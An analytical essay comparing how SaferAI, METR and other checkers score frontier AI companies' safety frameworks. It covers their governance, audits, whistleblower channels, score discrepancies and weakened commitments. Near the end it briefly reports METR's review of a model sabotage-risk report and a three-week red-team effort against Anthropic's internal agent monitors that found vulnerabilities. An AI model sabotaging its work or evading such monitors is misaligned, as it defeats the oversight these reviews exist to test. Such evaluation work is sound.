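Most companies are reasonably clear about how they decide whether a model may go ahead. Stelling and colleagues report that nine of the twelve scored at least 50% on this, although their detailed table gives ten. xAI and Cohere scored lowest, at 10% each. At Microsoft, executive officers or their delegates make the final decision after receiving the test results and a written recommendation. At Amazon, the testing team reports any model that crosses a threshold to the chief security officer, the lawyers, and the senior vice president over the team that built the model. Senior leadership must then approve the safeguards before release.

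The companies wrote much less about who could stop the people in charge. Amazon's arrangement brings unfavorable findings to the right people, but at least one of them has an obvious interest in releasing the model. Only G42 has a formal risk committee at management level. Meta received 25% for mentioning a leadership team that approves releases, and nearly all the others received zero.

Risk ownership means that a specific person is responsible for each risk. Microsoft came closest by giving the authority to designated senior executives. xAI wrote that it would integrate "the approach of designating risk owners" but didn't name any.

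OpenAI has the most developed advisory committee. Its Safety Advisory Group reviews test results, judges how dangerous a model's abilities are and how much risk remains after safeguards, and recommends what to do next. SaferAI gave it 90% as an advisory body but only 50% for its ability to challenge management, because OpenAI's leadership can make decisions without waiting for the group's advice.

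Anthropic has a strong individual post but no standing committee. Its Responsible Scaling Officer approves training and deployment decisions and oversees how the company implements its policy. By SaferAI's count, nine of the twelve companies have no comparable role. SaferAI couldn't tell whether the officer belongs to the "first line", which makes the decisions, or the "second line", which advises on them and challenges them. If the same person is supposed to both approve and question a launch, the post gives the company less protection than its title suggests. Other staff can comment on the risk reports, but Anthropic promises only that their comments will inform the final decision "in some circumstances".

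G42's committee also has a mixed role. Besides the 90%, it earned G42 half marks for challenging management, because it plausibly does so. But its members are managers, and they report serious breaches to G42's executive leadership. SaferAI helped write G42's framework, but SaferAI's general finding doesn't depend on that company, since the peer ceiling for governance would still be about 70% without it.

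### The board and the auditors

Two companies, OpenAI and Naver, have a board-level committee with clear responsibility for these decisions, and SaferAI gave both 90%. At OpenAI, the board's Safety and Security Committee can demand reports from the leadership and review its decisions, and the board can reverse them. Naver describes a centre where teams discuss the risks of AI, a working group that chooses which issues to raise, and a board or risk management committee that makes the final decision.

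Naver's 90% seems generous. Its board makes the final decision only on issues that the working group refers to it, and Naver doesn't explain when the group has to do so, whereas OpenAI's committee can ask for information itself. Magic promises its board a quarterly report and immediate notice if its models exceed certain test scores, but it got 10%, presumably because SaferAI was looking for a committee. In a small company, regular reports to the whole board may work just as well.

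Anthropic's board approves changes to the company's policy and receives its risk reports, but it has no designated risk committee, so Anthropic scored 25% for board oversight. It scored 75% for the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the board, while no other company scored above 10% for such a body. Anthropic consults the trust on policy changes and sends it the reasons for a deployment decision before going ahead. The score may not have been higher because consultation doesn't give the trust a veto.

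Internal audit is the weakest of the governance practices that are standard in other industries. Seven companies scored zero: OpenAI, Meta, Amazon, Nvidia, Magic, Naver and Cohere. Microsoft scored highest, at 50%, based on part of one sentence, where it writes that its ordinary corporate governance, "including independent internal audit and board oversight", applies to the framework. SaferAI wasn't sure whether Microsoft's auditors would examine AI risks or only check whether staff had followed the rules. G42 also promises internal audits, but for compliance with its policy.

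External audits have the same limitation. G42 commits to a yearly audit of its compliance with its framework. Anthropic commits to an outside review about once a year, but only of "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer could confirm that Anthropic had written the required report on a model and sent it to the right people without judging whether its conclusion was correct. Such reviews are still worth having, though they are more likely to catch a company that skips its own procedures than one that carries them out badly. Few of the other companies promise even this much.

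### Culture and raising concerns

A framework is poor evidence of a company's culture, because no company would write that its staff don't care about risk. xAI exceeded its own honesty limit within a week of publishing it, yet SaferAI gave the company 50% for its leaders' commitment to safety, one of the four highest scores. SaferAI relied on sentences such as "xAI seriously considers safety and security while developing and advancing AI models".

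More specific practices deserve more credit. Nvidia came first for risk culture because it plans regular safety drills and interviews its engineers to find early signs of danger that formal tests might miss. Those interviews could be valuable because engineers often know about a problem before anyone has measured it, but Nvidia may not act on what they say.

Channels for raising concerns are easier to assess, because a company either offers protection to the people who use them or doesn't. Anthropic lets employees report breaches anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, promises a policy against retaliation, and provides a way to take complaints about the officer to the board. It also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements (contracts that forbid criticism of the company) to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public. Microsoft offers anonymity and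 protection from retaliation through its existing channels. OpenAI has a policy for raising concerns, but SaferAI marked the company down for not promising in its framework to protect people who use the policy.

xAI's 75% is harder to understand. In the passage that METR quotes, xAI offers whistleblower protection to employees who tell government agencies about imminent threats to public safety. This wouldn't obviously cover an engineer who noticed that the company had skipped a test.

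The low scores matter less in California now than they would have when the companies signed in Seoul. SB 53 forbids frontier developers to retaliate against covered employees who report, among other things, a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report such dangers internally. An employee may therefore have legal protection even if the company's framework doesn't mention it.

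### How Google DeepMind can pass one check and fail the other

METR gave Google DeepMind its accountability mark for a passage about sharing information with governments. If Google found that a model had reached one of its capability thresholds and posed "an unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety", it would "aim to share information" with the appropriate authorities where this would help the development of safe AI. It might also consider telling other organisations. Google doesn't say in this passage who inside the company is responsible for anything, so it is very weak evidence on paragraph VI. It is somewhat relevant to the promise in paragraph VII to share information with trusted outsiders.

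Under policy updates, METR also quotes Google's promise to assess at least once a year whether it has adhered to its framework, and to have the "appropriate corporate governance bodies" review that assessment. This is a compliance check of a kind, so it supports the mark better than the quotation METR chose, although Google doesn't identify the bodies.

In version 2.0 of its framework, Google named the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council, the Google DeepMind Responsibility and Safety Council, and the Google Trust & Compliance Council. In version 3.0, from September 2025, it replaced all three with an "appropriate governance function". Stelling and colleagues lowered Google's score for advisory bodies as a result. METR's mark didn't change, because METR checks only whether an element is present, not how detailed it is.

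The earlier wording wasn't perfect either, because Google joined the three names with "and/or" and didn't specify which council would handle a particular decision. But a reporter or an employee could have asked whether the AGI Safety Council had discussed a certain model, and Google would have had to answer or refuse. It is hard to ask the same question about an appropriate governance function.

SaferAI gave Google 11% for governance overall. Google scored 50% on two of the twenty criteria, its rules for deciding whether a model may proceed and its system for tracking risks, and these two account for nearly half of its overall score. It scored zero on eight others, including risk owners, an executive risk officer, a board committee and channels for raising concerns.

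None of this shows that Google is badly governed. The three councils may still meet, perhaps under other names, and SaferAI itself warns that a company can simplify its public documents without changing what it does. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which considers more than the frameworks, gave Google DeepMind a C- for governance and accountability, the third-best grade of nine companies. The stronger complaint is that Google promised in Seoul to tell the public about its internal arrangements and now tells them less than it did in early 2025. It could have avoided most of this criticism by adding a sentence on what happened to the councils.

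### Two sets of governance scores

The detailed table at the back of SaferAI's paper gives five companies higher governance scores than the main results do, and some of these higher scores also appear in the discussion. The main results are better to use.

| | Main results | Detailed table | Criterion that explains all or most of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| G42 | 38% | 42% | Internal audit: 10% or 50% |
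| OpenAI | 35% | 39% | External audit: 50% or 75% |
| Microsoft | 24% | 27% | Internal audit: 50% or 75% |
| xAI | 16% | 19% | Risk owners: 25% or 75% |
| Google DeepMind | 11% | 12% | Internal audit: 10% or 25% |
| Peer ceiling | 75% | 78% | Internal audit: 50% or 75% |

The last column comes from comparing the two sets of scores, and it suggests that the discrepancies aren't arithmetic errors. Giving G42 10% for internal audit instead of 50% lowers its governance score by four points, which accounts for the whole difference between 42% and 38%. The changes for xAI and Google DeepMind can be explained in the same way. SaferAI seems to have revised some criteria without updating the whole paper. The main results are preferable because they match the written explanations more closely. Even there, the paper is inconsistent about G42's internal audit, which it also scores at 25%.

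The top three companies stay in the same order in both versions, but the mismatch is a sign of how much the scores depend on judgement. One vague sentence about risk owners could earn xAI either 25% or 75%, depending on how SaferAI read it, and the choice changed xAI's governance score by about three points. A gap of three or four points between two companies therefore shouldn't count for much.

### Whether companies are ignoring practices they could copy

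The typical company scores 55 percentage points below the peer ceiling on governance, a far larger gap than in any other part of the scoring. SaferAI suggests that this may be a problem of adoption, since AI companies could copy the risk officers, board committees and auditors used in older industries.

Skill and money don't seem to be the main reasons companies differ on governance. Nearly every arrangement on SaferAI's list exists at some AI company, and several cost little. G42's risk committee, for example, consists of four people who already worked there. Google had three named councils and removed the names. The companies that lead in AI also aren't consistently ahead on governance. Anthropic and OpenAI are near the top, but xAI, Meta and Google DeepMind are all below the median. If skill or money mattered most, Google and Meta would probably score higher than G42.

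A more likely obstacle is that independent oversight takes power away from the people who would have to introduce it. OpenAI's leadership keeps responsibility for all final decisions, including whether to accept the remaining risk. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide. These companies are clearly familiar with risk committees, and may have considered giving one a veto and decided against it.

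But the adoption argument explains less of the gap than it seems to. One reason is that the peer ceiling adds together arrangements that can partly replace each other. Anthropic has a risk officer and an outside trust, while OpenAI has an advisory group and a board committee. Each loses points for lacking what the other has, although it isn't obvious that a company needs all four. So some of the gap between Anthropic's 49% and the 75% ceiling comes from choosing one design over another.

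Another possibility, which SaferAI itself raises, is that large companies have established governance practices but have not built them into their frameworks or described them there. Microsoft received half marks for internal audit on the basis of very little text. Other big companies could presumably earn similar credit by adding a sentence that connects the framework to the auditors they already employ. This would raise their scores a lot, possibly without any change in their conduct.

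Audit also depends on risk analysis, because auditors need a standard to check against, and SaferAI thinks companies may still need new methods for that analysis. A bank's auditors can check whether a loan book exceeded a limit, but if an AI company has promised only to keep risk "acceptable", its auditors can check little more than whether the right people signed off. This may be partly why Anthropic restricted its outside review to procedure. Companies would need clearer limits as well as better auditors, so governance and risk analysis are less separate than SaferAI's explanation implies.

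The adoption argument seems right about committees, risk officers and channels for raising concerns, which a company could set up within months. It is only partly right about audit, and the new rules may not help much there either. In the passages that METR reproduces, the European code of practice requires companies to assign responsibility for overseeing, managing and monitoring risks and for giving assurance that the work is adequate, but it lists an internal audit department only "if available". SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they institute internal governance practices, but the quoted passage doesn't specify which ones.

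### The promise of "sufficient resources"

Paragraph VI also contains a promise about resources, which the checkers seem to have examined least. METR's definition of accountability doesn't mention resources. SaferAI includes the phrase "sufficient resources" in one governance criterion, on executive risk officers, but doesn't score it separately. Anthropic got 75% on that criterion, partly because its officer's duties include overseeing "the allocation of sufficient resources". Readers can learn from this who is responsible for providing the resources, but not how many staff the officer has.

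SaferAI also asks about resources in its criteria on searching for unknown dangers, which are separate from governance. Every company did badly on these criteria. To score well, a company has to explain why its testers' time, access and resources are adequate.

The other two checkers don't seem to fill the gap. AI Lab Watch keeps its page of commitments separate from its scorecard, so a company's score doesn't measure whether it kept paragraph VI. The Midas Project publicised findings about missing frameworks and vague thresholds, not about who is accountable inside a company or how well it funds the work.

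An outsider may not be able to test this, because no agreed figure exists for how many people or how much computing power a safety team needs, and a company with a small team might be more efficient. Companies could still make the question easier to discuss by publishing how many staff work on carrying out the framework, what share of computing power they receive, and how many days testers had with the final version of a model before its release. If any of these numbers fell, outsiders would at least have reason to ask why, especially if the company's models were becoming more dangerous. Very little of this information would help a thief or a competitor, so the exceptions in paragraph VII are a poor excuse for withholding it.

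## Comparing scores between checkers and over time

SaferAI gives Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. AI Lab Watch also gives Google DeepMind 20% but gives Meta only 5%, according to SaferAI's paper, *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Meta therefore looks about level with Google DeepMind in one rating and far behind it in the other.

Both checkers give Google 20%, but this is a coincidence. They use different criteria and weights, so their points aren't equivalent. Comparing the order of the companies and roughly how far apart they are is safer. The Future of Life Institute's order agrees with AI Lab Watch's. In July 2025 the institute gave Google a C- and Meta a D, TIME reported. A year later, according to the institute, Meta had climbed from sixth place to fourth but was still behind Google.

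### Why Meta does better with SaferAI

Much of the disagreement comes from what each checker reads. SaferAI scores only the frameworks, so a company gets no points for its safety research. AI Lab Watch looks for any public evidence of what a company does and has a category for safety research. SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, told TIME that Google does some good safety research but scored comparatively low because it makes few solid commitments in its policies.

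The checkers also use different standards. SaferAI checks whether a company has promised the precautions normal in older dangerous industries. Meta's framework fits this standard well because it includes catastrophe scenarios. AI Lab Watch scores actions that Stein-Perlman thinks would reduce extreme risks. A written scenario would probably earn little credit from AI Lab Watch, because it doesn't show that Meta has tested a model or protected its weights.

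Even within SaferAI's scoring, each company is ahead on some criteria, as this selection shows.

| What SaferAI looked for | Meta | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the harm the company won't accept | 75% | 10% |
| Capability thresholds described in words | 50% | 25% |
| Rules for deciding whether a model may proceed | 75% | 50% |
| Public reporting on risks | 50% | 25% |
| Reasons why the required safeguards are enough at each threshold | 25% | 50% |
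| Monitoring of outside changes that affect risk, such as more capable attackers | 25% | 50% |
| Checks that safeguards still work | 50% | 75% |

SaferAI's result for Meta and Google is best read as a tie, because their order depends on how SaferAI weights its four categories. Both companies average 23% across risk identification, risk analysis and risk treatment. Meta's one-point lead comes entirely from governance, where it scored 15% to Google's 12%. Google would have been ahead if SaferAI had given risk treatment a weight of more than about 32%, instead of 25%, and split the rest equally among the other three categories.

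Stelling and colleagues also attribute the result to Google's heavier use of discretionary language, such as its statement that safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary". (A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a model is safe enough for a particular use.) This example supports their explanation poorly, because the statement falls under the criterion on whether safeguards still work, on which Google scored highest of the twelve companies. Other passages support it better, such as the list of safeguards against misuse that Google only "may include". Wording affects AI Lab Watch's scores less, because it can credit a safeguard that a company has put in place even if the company's framework never promised it.

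SaferAI's rating is more useful for judging what Meta has committed to, and AI Lab Watch's is more useful for judging how much safety work outsiders could see from Meta in 2025.

### METR's tally beside SaferAI's scores

Six companies have all nine of METR's elements, but their SaferAI scores range from 18% to 34%. The table groups all twelve companies by how many elements METR counted for each.

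| Elements METR found | Companies, with SaferAI's scores |
|---|---|
| 9 | Anthropic 34%, OpenAI 33%, G42 24%, Meta 21%, Google DeepMind 20%, Microsoft 18% |
| 8 | Amazon 18% |
| 7 | Magic 11% |
| 6 | xAI 16% |
| 5 | Nvidia 16%, Naver 10% |
| 4 | Cohere 8% |

The two checkers' rankings are more alike than their numbers. The six companies with all nine of METR's elements are also SaferAI's top six, although Microsoft is barely ahead of Amazon. Magic is the clearest exception, with two more elements than Nvidia but a lower SaferAI score. Part of the reason is governance, on which Nvidia scored 23% and Magic 10%. Governance makes up a quarter of SaferAI's score, whereas accountability is only one of METR's nine elements.

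METR's marks don't show most of the differences reflected in SaferAI's scores. METR credits eleven companies, including Amazon and Meta, with measures to protect their model weights, but SaferAI gave Amazon 74% for its security measures and Meta 10%. Amazon spends nearly three pages on the subject and names the encryption standards it uses.

The same thing happens with testing schedules. METR found timelines for testing in nine frameworks, but SaferAI gave seven companies 10% or less for how often they commit to test. Only three companies lack METR's mark, so at least four of those seven have it. METR accepts, for example, a statement that the company tests before deployment or during training. SaferAI looks for a regular interval and gave its full score only to Anthropic, which specifies one in both months and added computing power.

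METR's and SaferAI's marks for xAI's security are hard to reconcile. METR credits xAI with measures to protect its weights, but SaferAI gave it 0% because xAI wrote only that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards". The zero seems slightly harsh, since SaferAI's scale allows 10% for a bare acknowledgement, but readers could take METR's mark to mean that xAI had described its security in some detail.

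### SaferAI's scores since 2024

SaferAI's first ratings, in October 2024, scored six companies from 0 to 5 after its researchers read everything the companies had made public. Anthropic came first with 2.2, and xAI got 0 because it had published almost nothing about managing risk, according to *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds* (Chow, 2024). In the second round, in July 2025, SaferAI scored only the frameworks, on 65 criteria, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025). The last column of the table has the scores from the current version of SaferAI's paper.

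| Company | October 2024 | As a percentage | July 2025 | Current |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.2 out of 5, "moderate" | 44% | 35% | 34% |
| OpenAI | "Weak" | Not reported | 33% | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | "Weak" | About 28% | 20% | 20% |
| Meta | "Very weak" | 14% | 22% | 21% |
| xAI | 0 out of 5, the lowest possible | 0% | 18% | 16% |

The 44% is 2.2 divided by 5. Meta's 14% comes from MLex's *AI companies' risk-management regimes are largely inadequate, reports find* (2025), and Google's figure is an estimate based on Semafor's report that Google's first-round score was twice Meta's. Mistral AI was also rated "very weak" in 2024 but had no framework for SaferAI to score later.

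Anthropic lost about nine points between the first two rounds and Google about eight. SaferAI changed its method between those rounds, so the drops don't show that either company had become less careful. It counted research papers and model cards in 2024 but not in 2025. Anthropic and Google were first and second in 2024, so they probably had more of this credit to lose than the other companies. SaferAI told TIME that its method had also become more detailed, which explained some of the differences.

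The addition of governance may have been part of that. Chow says the first round covered red-teaming, threat modelling (working out how someone could misuse a model) and ways of reducing risk, and doesn't mention governance. If SaferAI added it later, this would help explain Google's fall, because governance lowers Google's current average from 23% to 20%. It wouldn't explain Anthropic's fall, because governance is Anthropic's highest-scoring area.

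Anthropic's score also fell because its policy changed. Anthropic had committed to deal with insider threats, such as employees stealing or leaking a model, by the time it released models of Claude 4's calibre. It removed those commitments in May 2025, days before it released the Claude 4 models. Campos called this "very bad process" in TIME. That change explains only part of the nine-point fall, and the totals don't show how much. To find out, SaferAI would have to score Anthropic's October 2024 policy with the 2025 criteria.

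The evidence about Google is weaker. Campos called the company's release of Gemini 2.5 without safety information an "egregious failure". That serious complaint is about conduct and shouldn't have affected a score for the framework alone. Google had revised its framework between the two rounds, so weaker wording may have contributed. A spokesperson replied that the reports didn't take all of Google DeepMind's safety efforts into account, which is true of any rating based on one document per company.

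The rises are easier to explain, because Meta and xAI each published a first framework in February 2025, shortly before the Seoul deadline. Campos had said in October 2024 that he hoped xAI would publish something within six months, and it did so in about four. But xAI's 18% was for a draft full of placeholders, so the increase shows only that the company had begun to write down its plans.

Stelling and colleagues write that they now keep the method fixed so that observers can track companies over time. This makes the last two columns of the table more comparable than the first two, but the marking still seems to have changed. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) has a table with the same headings and numbering as SaferAI's, presumably from SaferAI's July round. Meta's score for risk identification is 33% in that table and 23% now. Judging by the weights,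 most of the fall was in risk modelling, the analysis of how a danger could lead to harm, where Meta's score fell from about 70% to 41%. Over the same period, OpenAI's score for classifying known risks rose from 30% to 63%.

Anthropic's score fell from 35% to 34% and Meta's from 22% to 21%, changes too small to be meaningful. SaferAI mentions new frameworks from xAI and Google during its analysis, but none from Anthropic or Meta, so it most likely interpreted the same documents differently. When one company revised its framework, SaferAI rechecked the other companies' scores for consistency, so a company's score could change even if its framework had not. This is a reasonable way to make the ranking fairer, but it makes comparisons over time less reliable.

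### Revisions that changed a promise

It is better to compare a framework's wording before and after a revision. SaferAI did this for xAI's August 2025 framework, which replaced the February draft, and for version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, which replaced version 2.0 in September 2025. The table lists some of the changes and the scores that fell because of them.

| Company | Earlier version | Later version | Scores that fell |
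|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Commits to having outside experts test its safeguards | "May" give outside experts unredacted versions of its publications | Outside checks on safeguards, external audit |
| xAI | "Would" take certain steps in an emergency | "May" take them | Escalation, information sharing |
| Google DeepMind | Safety cases "will be updated" through red-teaming and new threat models | They "may be updated if deemed necessary" | Monitoring of safeguards |
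| Google DeepMind | Monitoring uses misuse incidents, further testing and updated threat models | Monitoring has no listed sources | Monitoring of safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | A threshold for AI that substantially accelerates AI research, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate | The same threshold, measured against "historical rates" | Capability thresholds, risk tolerance |
| Google DeepMind | Two cyber thresholds with quantitative benchmarks | One shared definition | Capability thresholds, risk tolerance |
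| Google DeepMind | No provision for comparing its risks with competitors' | Can use such comparisons to justify a release | Risk tolerance |

Google's new threshold for AI research is an example of a weaker promise. The old threshold was a doubling of the pace of research, which would have been hard to measure, but critics could have disputed Google's estimate. The new one is a substantial acceleration, and Google has much more room to decide that an acceleration isn't substantial. The clause about competitors is probably more important, because it lets Google accept a risk that it might otherwise have had to reduce. SaferAI also lowered Google's governance score for removing the names of its safety councils.

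Google's total does not reflect any of these changes. It was 20% in July 2025 for version 2.0 and is still 20% for version 3.0. Some of the changes affect very small parts of the score, such as the one to the councils, which fall under a criterion that contributes at most three-quarters of a point to the total. Google also gained elsewhere, or SaferAI marked it more generously. Its score for classifying known risks rose from 18% to 43%, if the Future of Life Institute's table is SaferAI's. METR's tally shows all nine elements for Google both before and after the revision.

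xAI's total fell only from 18% to 16%, which also hides larger changes. Going by the same table, its score for risk identification rose from 5% to 22%. Most of the gain came from risk modelling, where xAI went from about zero to 31%, helped by the five steps to a biological or chemical weapon in its August framework. To end up two points lower overall, xAI must have lost about eight points on average in the other three dimensions. That fits with the commitments it had weakened, though changes in marking may account for some of it.

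METR's tally for xAI rose from five elements to six over this period. METR added credit for conditions for halting deployment and for accountability in the new framework, but removed credit for a testing schedule. The new framework covered more subjects but committed xAI to less, so it isn't surprising that METR's tally improved while the other checker's result got worse.

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that some of the original promises may have been badly calibrated. A company can therefore have a good reason for weakening one.

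### Weakening a promise and giving reasons

The companies agreed in Seoul that they could change their approaches if they explained the changes publicly, so a company can weaken its framework and still keep the pledge.

SaferAI found no clear justification for xAI's and Google's changes. The pledge doesn't require companies to explain every edited sentence, so this doesn't prove that either company broke it. Google might argue that its post announcing version 3.0, "Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework", was explanation enough. But a company that explains what it has added should also explain what it has removed, especially if outsiders could have used the removed passages to check on it.

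Anthropic made a bigger change in February 2026 and explained it much better. Version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped its commitment to pause even if its competitors did not. Anthropic published extensive reasons, and SaferAI uses the revision as an example of how a company can change its framework openly. The explanation seems to meet the Seoul text's condition for changing an approach. But the text allows more than one answer on whether a policy without that commitment still does enough to manage risk, as outcome 1 requires.

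The promise Anthropic withdrew was valuable to outsiders because it didn't depend on what other companies did. Under version 2.2, a critic could have accused Anthropic of breaking its word if it had kept training a model without the required security. Under version 3, Anthropic may be able to answer that a pause would have had to include its competitors. Readers can still dispute the reasons Anthropic published for the change. There is a case for it, because a pause by one company may achieve little if the others carry on.

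A checker should therefore record separately whether a promise became weaker and whether the company gave reasons. SaferAI scores what a framework commits a company to do, so Anthropic would presumably lose points for the missing promise even if it explained the change well. Axios reported in July 2026 that the Future of Life Institute's reviewers had accused Anthropic and three competitors of "moving the goalposts" on their commitments to pause. The reviewers still ranked Anthropic first with a C+. It had received the same grade a year earlier, so an overall grade evidently does not always fall when a company drops one of its most important promises.

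### Which ratings cover the frameworks of late 2026

None of the four checkers seems to have compared or scored the frameworks that were in force in late 2026.

| Checker | Latest comparison or rating | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| The Midas Project | February 2025, the grades it publicised | Sixteen original signatories at the deadline |
| AI Lab Watch | September 2025, when maintenance stopped | Seven companies' safety practices |
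| METR | December 2025 | Twelve frameworks, including Anthropic's version 2.2 |
| SaferAI | December 2025, with a revised paper in 2026 | The same twelve companies, including Anthropic's version 2.2 |

SaferAI does not appear to have published another round of ratings since the revised paper. The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index is more recent, but it grades nine companies on 37 indicators, many of them unrelated to frameworks, so it can't replace either METR's comparison or SaferAI's scores.

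METR has spent much of 2026 examining particular companies. It reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6, and the section on automated research in Anthropic's broader February risk report. In March, a METR staff member finished three weeks of attacks on some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents inside the company, and found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR. In May, METR published a Frontier Risk Report covering February and March. This work reveals more about what companies do than a table of elements can, but it covers fewer companies and includes no scores that readers could compare with SaferAI's.

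The older ratings still apply to any framework that the company hasn't revised since. Anthropic and xAI have both issued new versions, so their scores need checking passage by passage. SaferAI's published quotations make this fairly easy. For example, SaferAI gave Anthropic 50% for its policy on halting development, partly because Anthropic had promised to pause the training of more capable models. That score no longer applies. Anthropic's 90% for letting staff report breaches anonymously would still be fair if the current policy contains the same passages.
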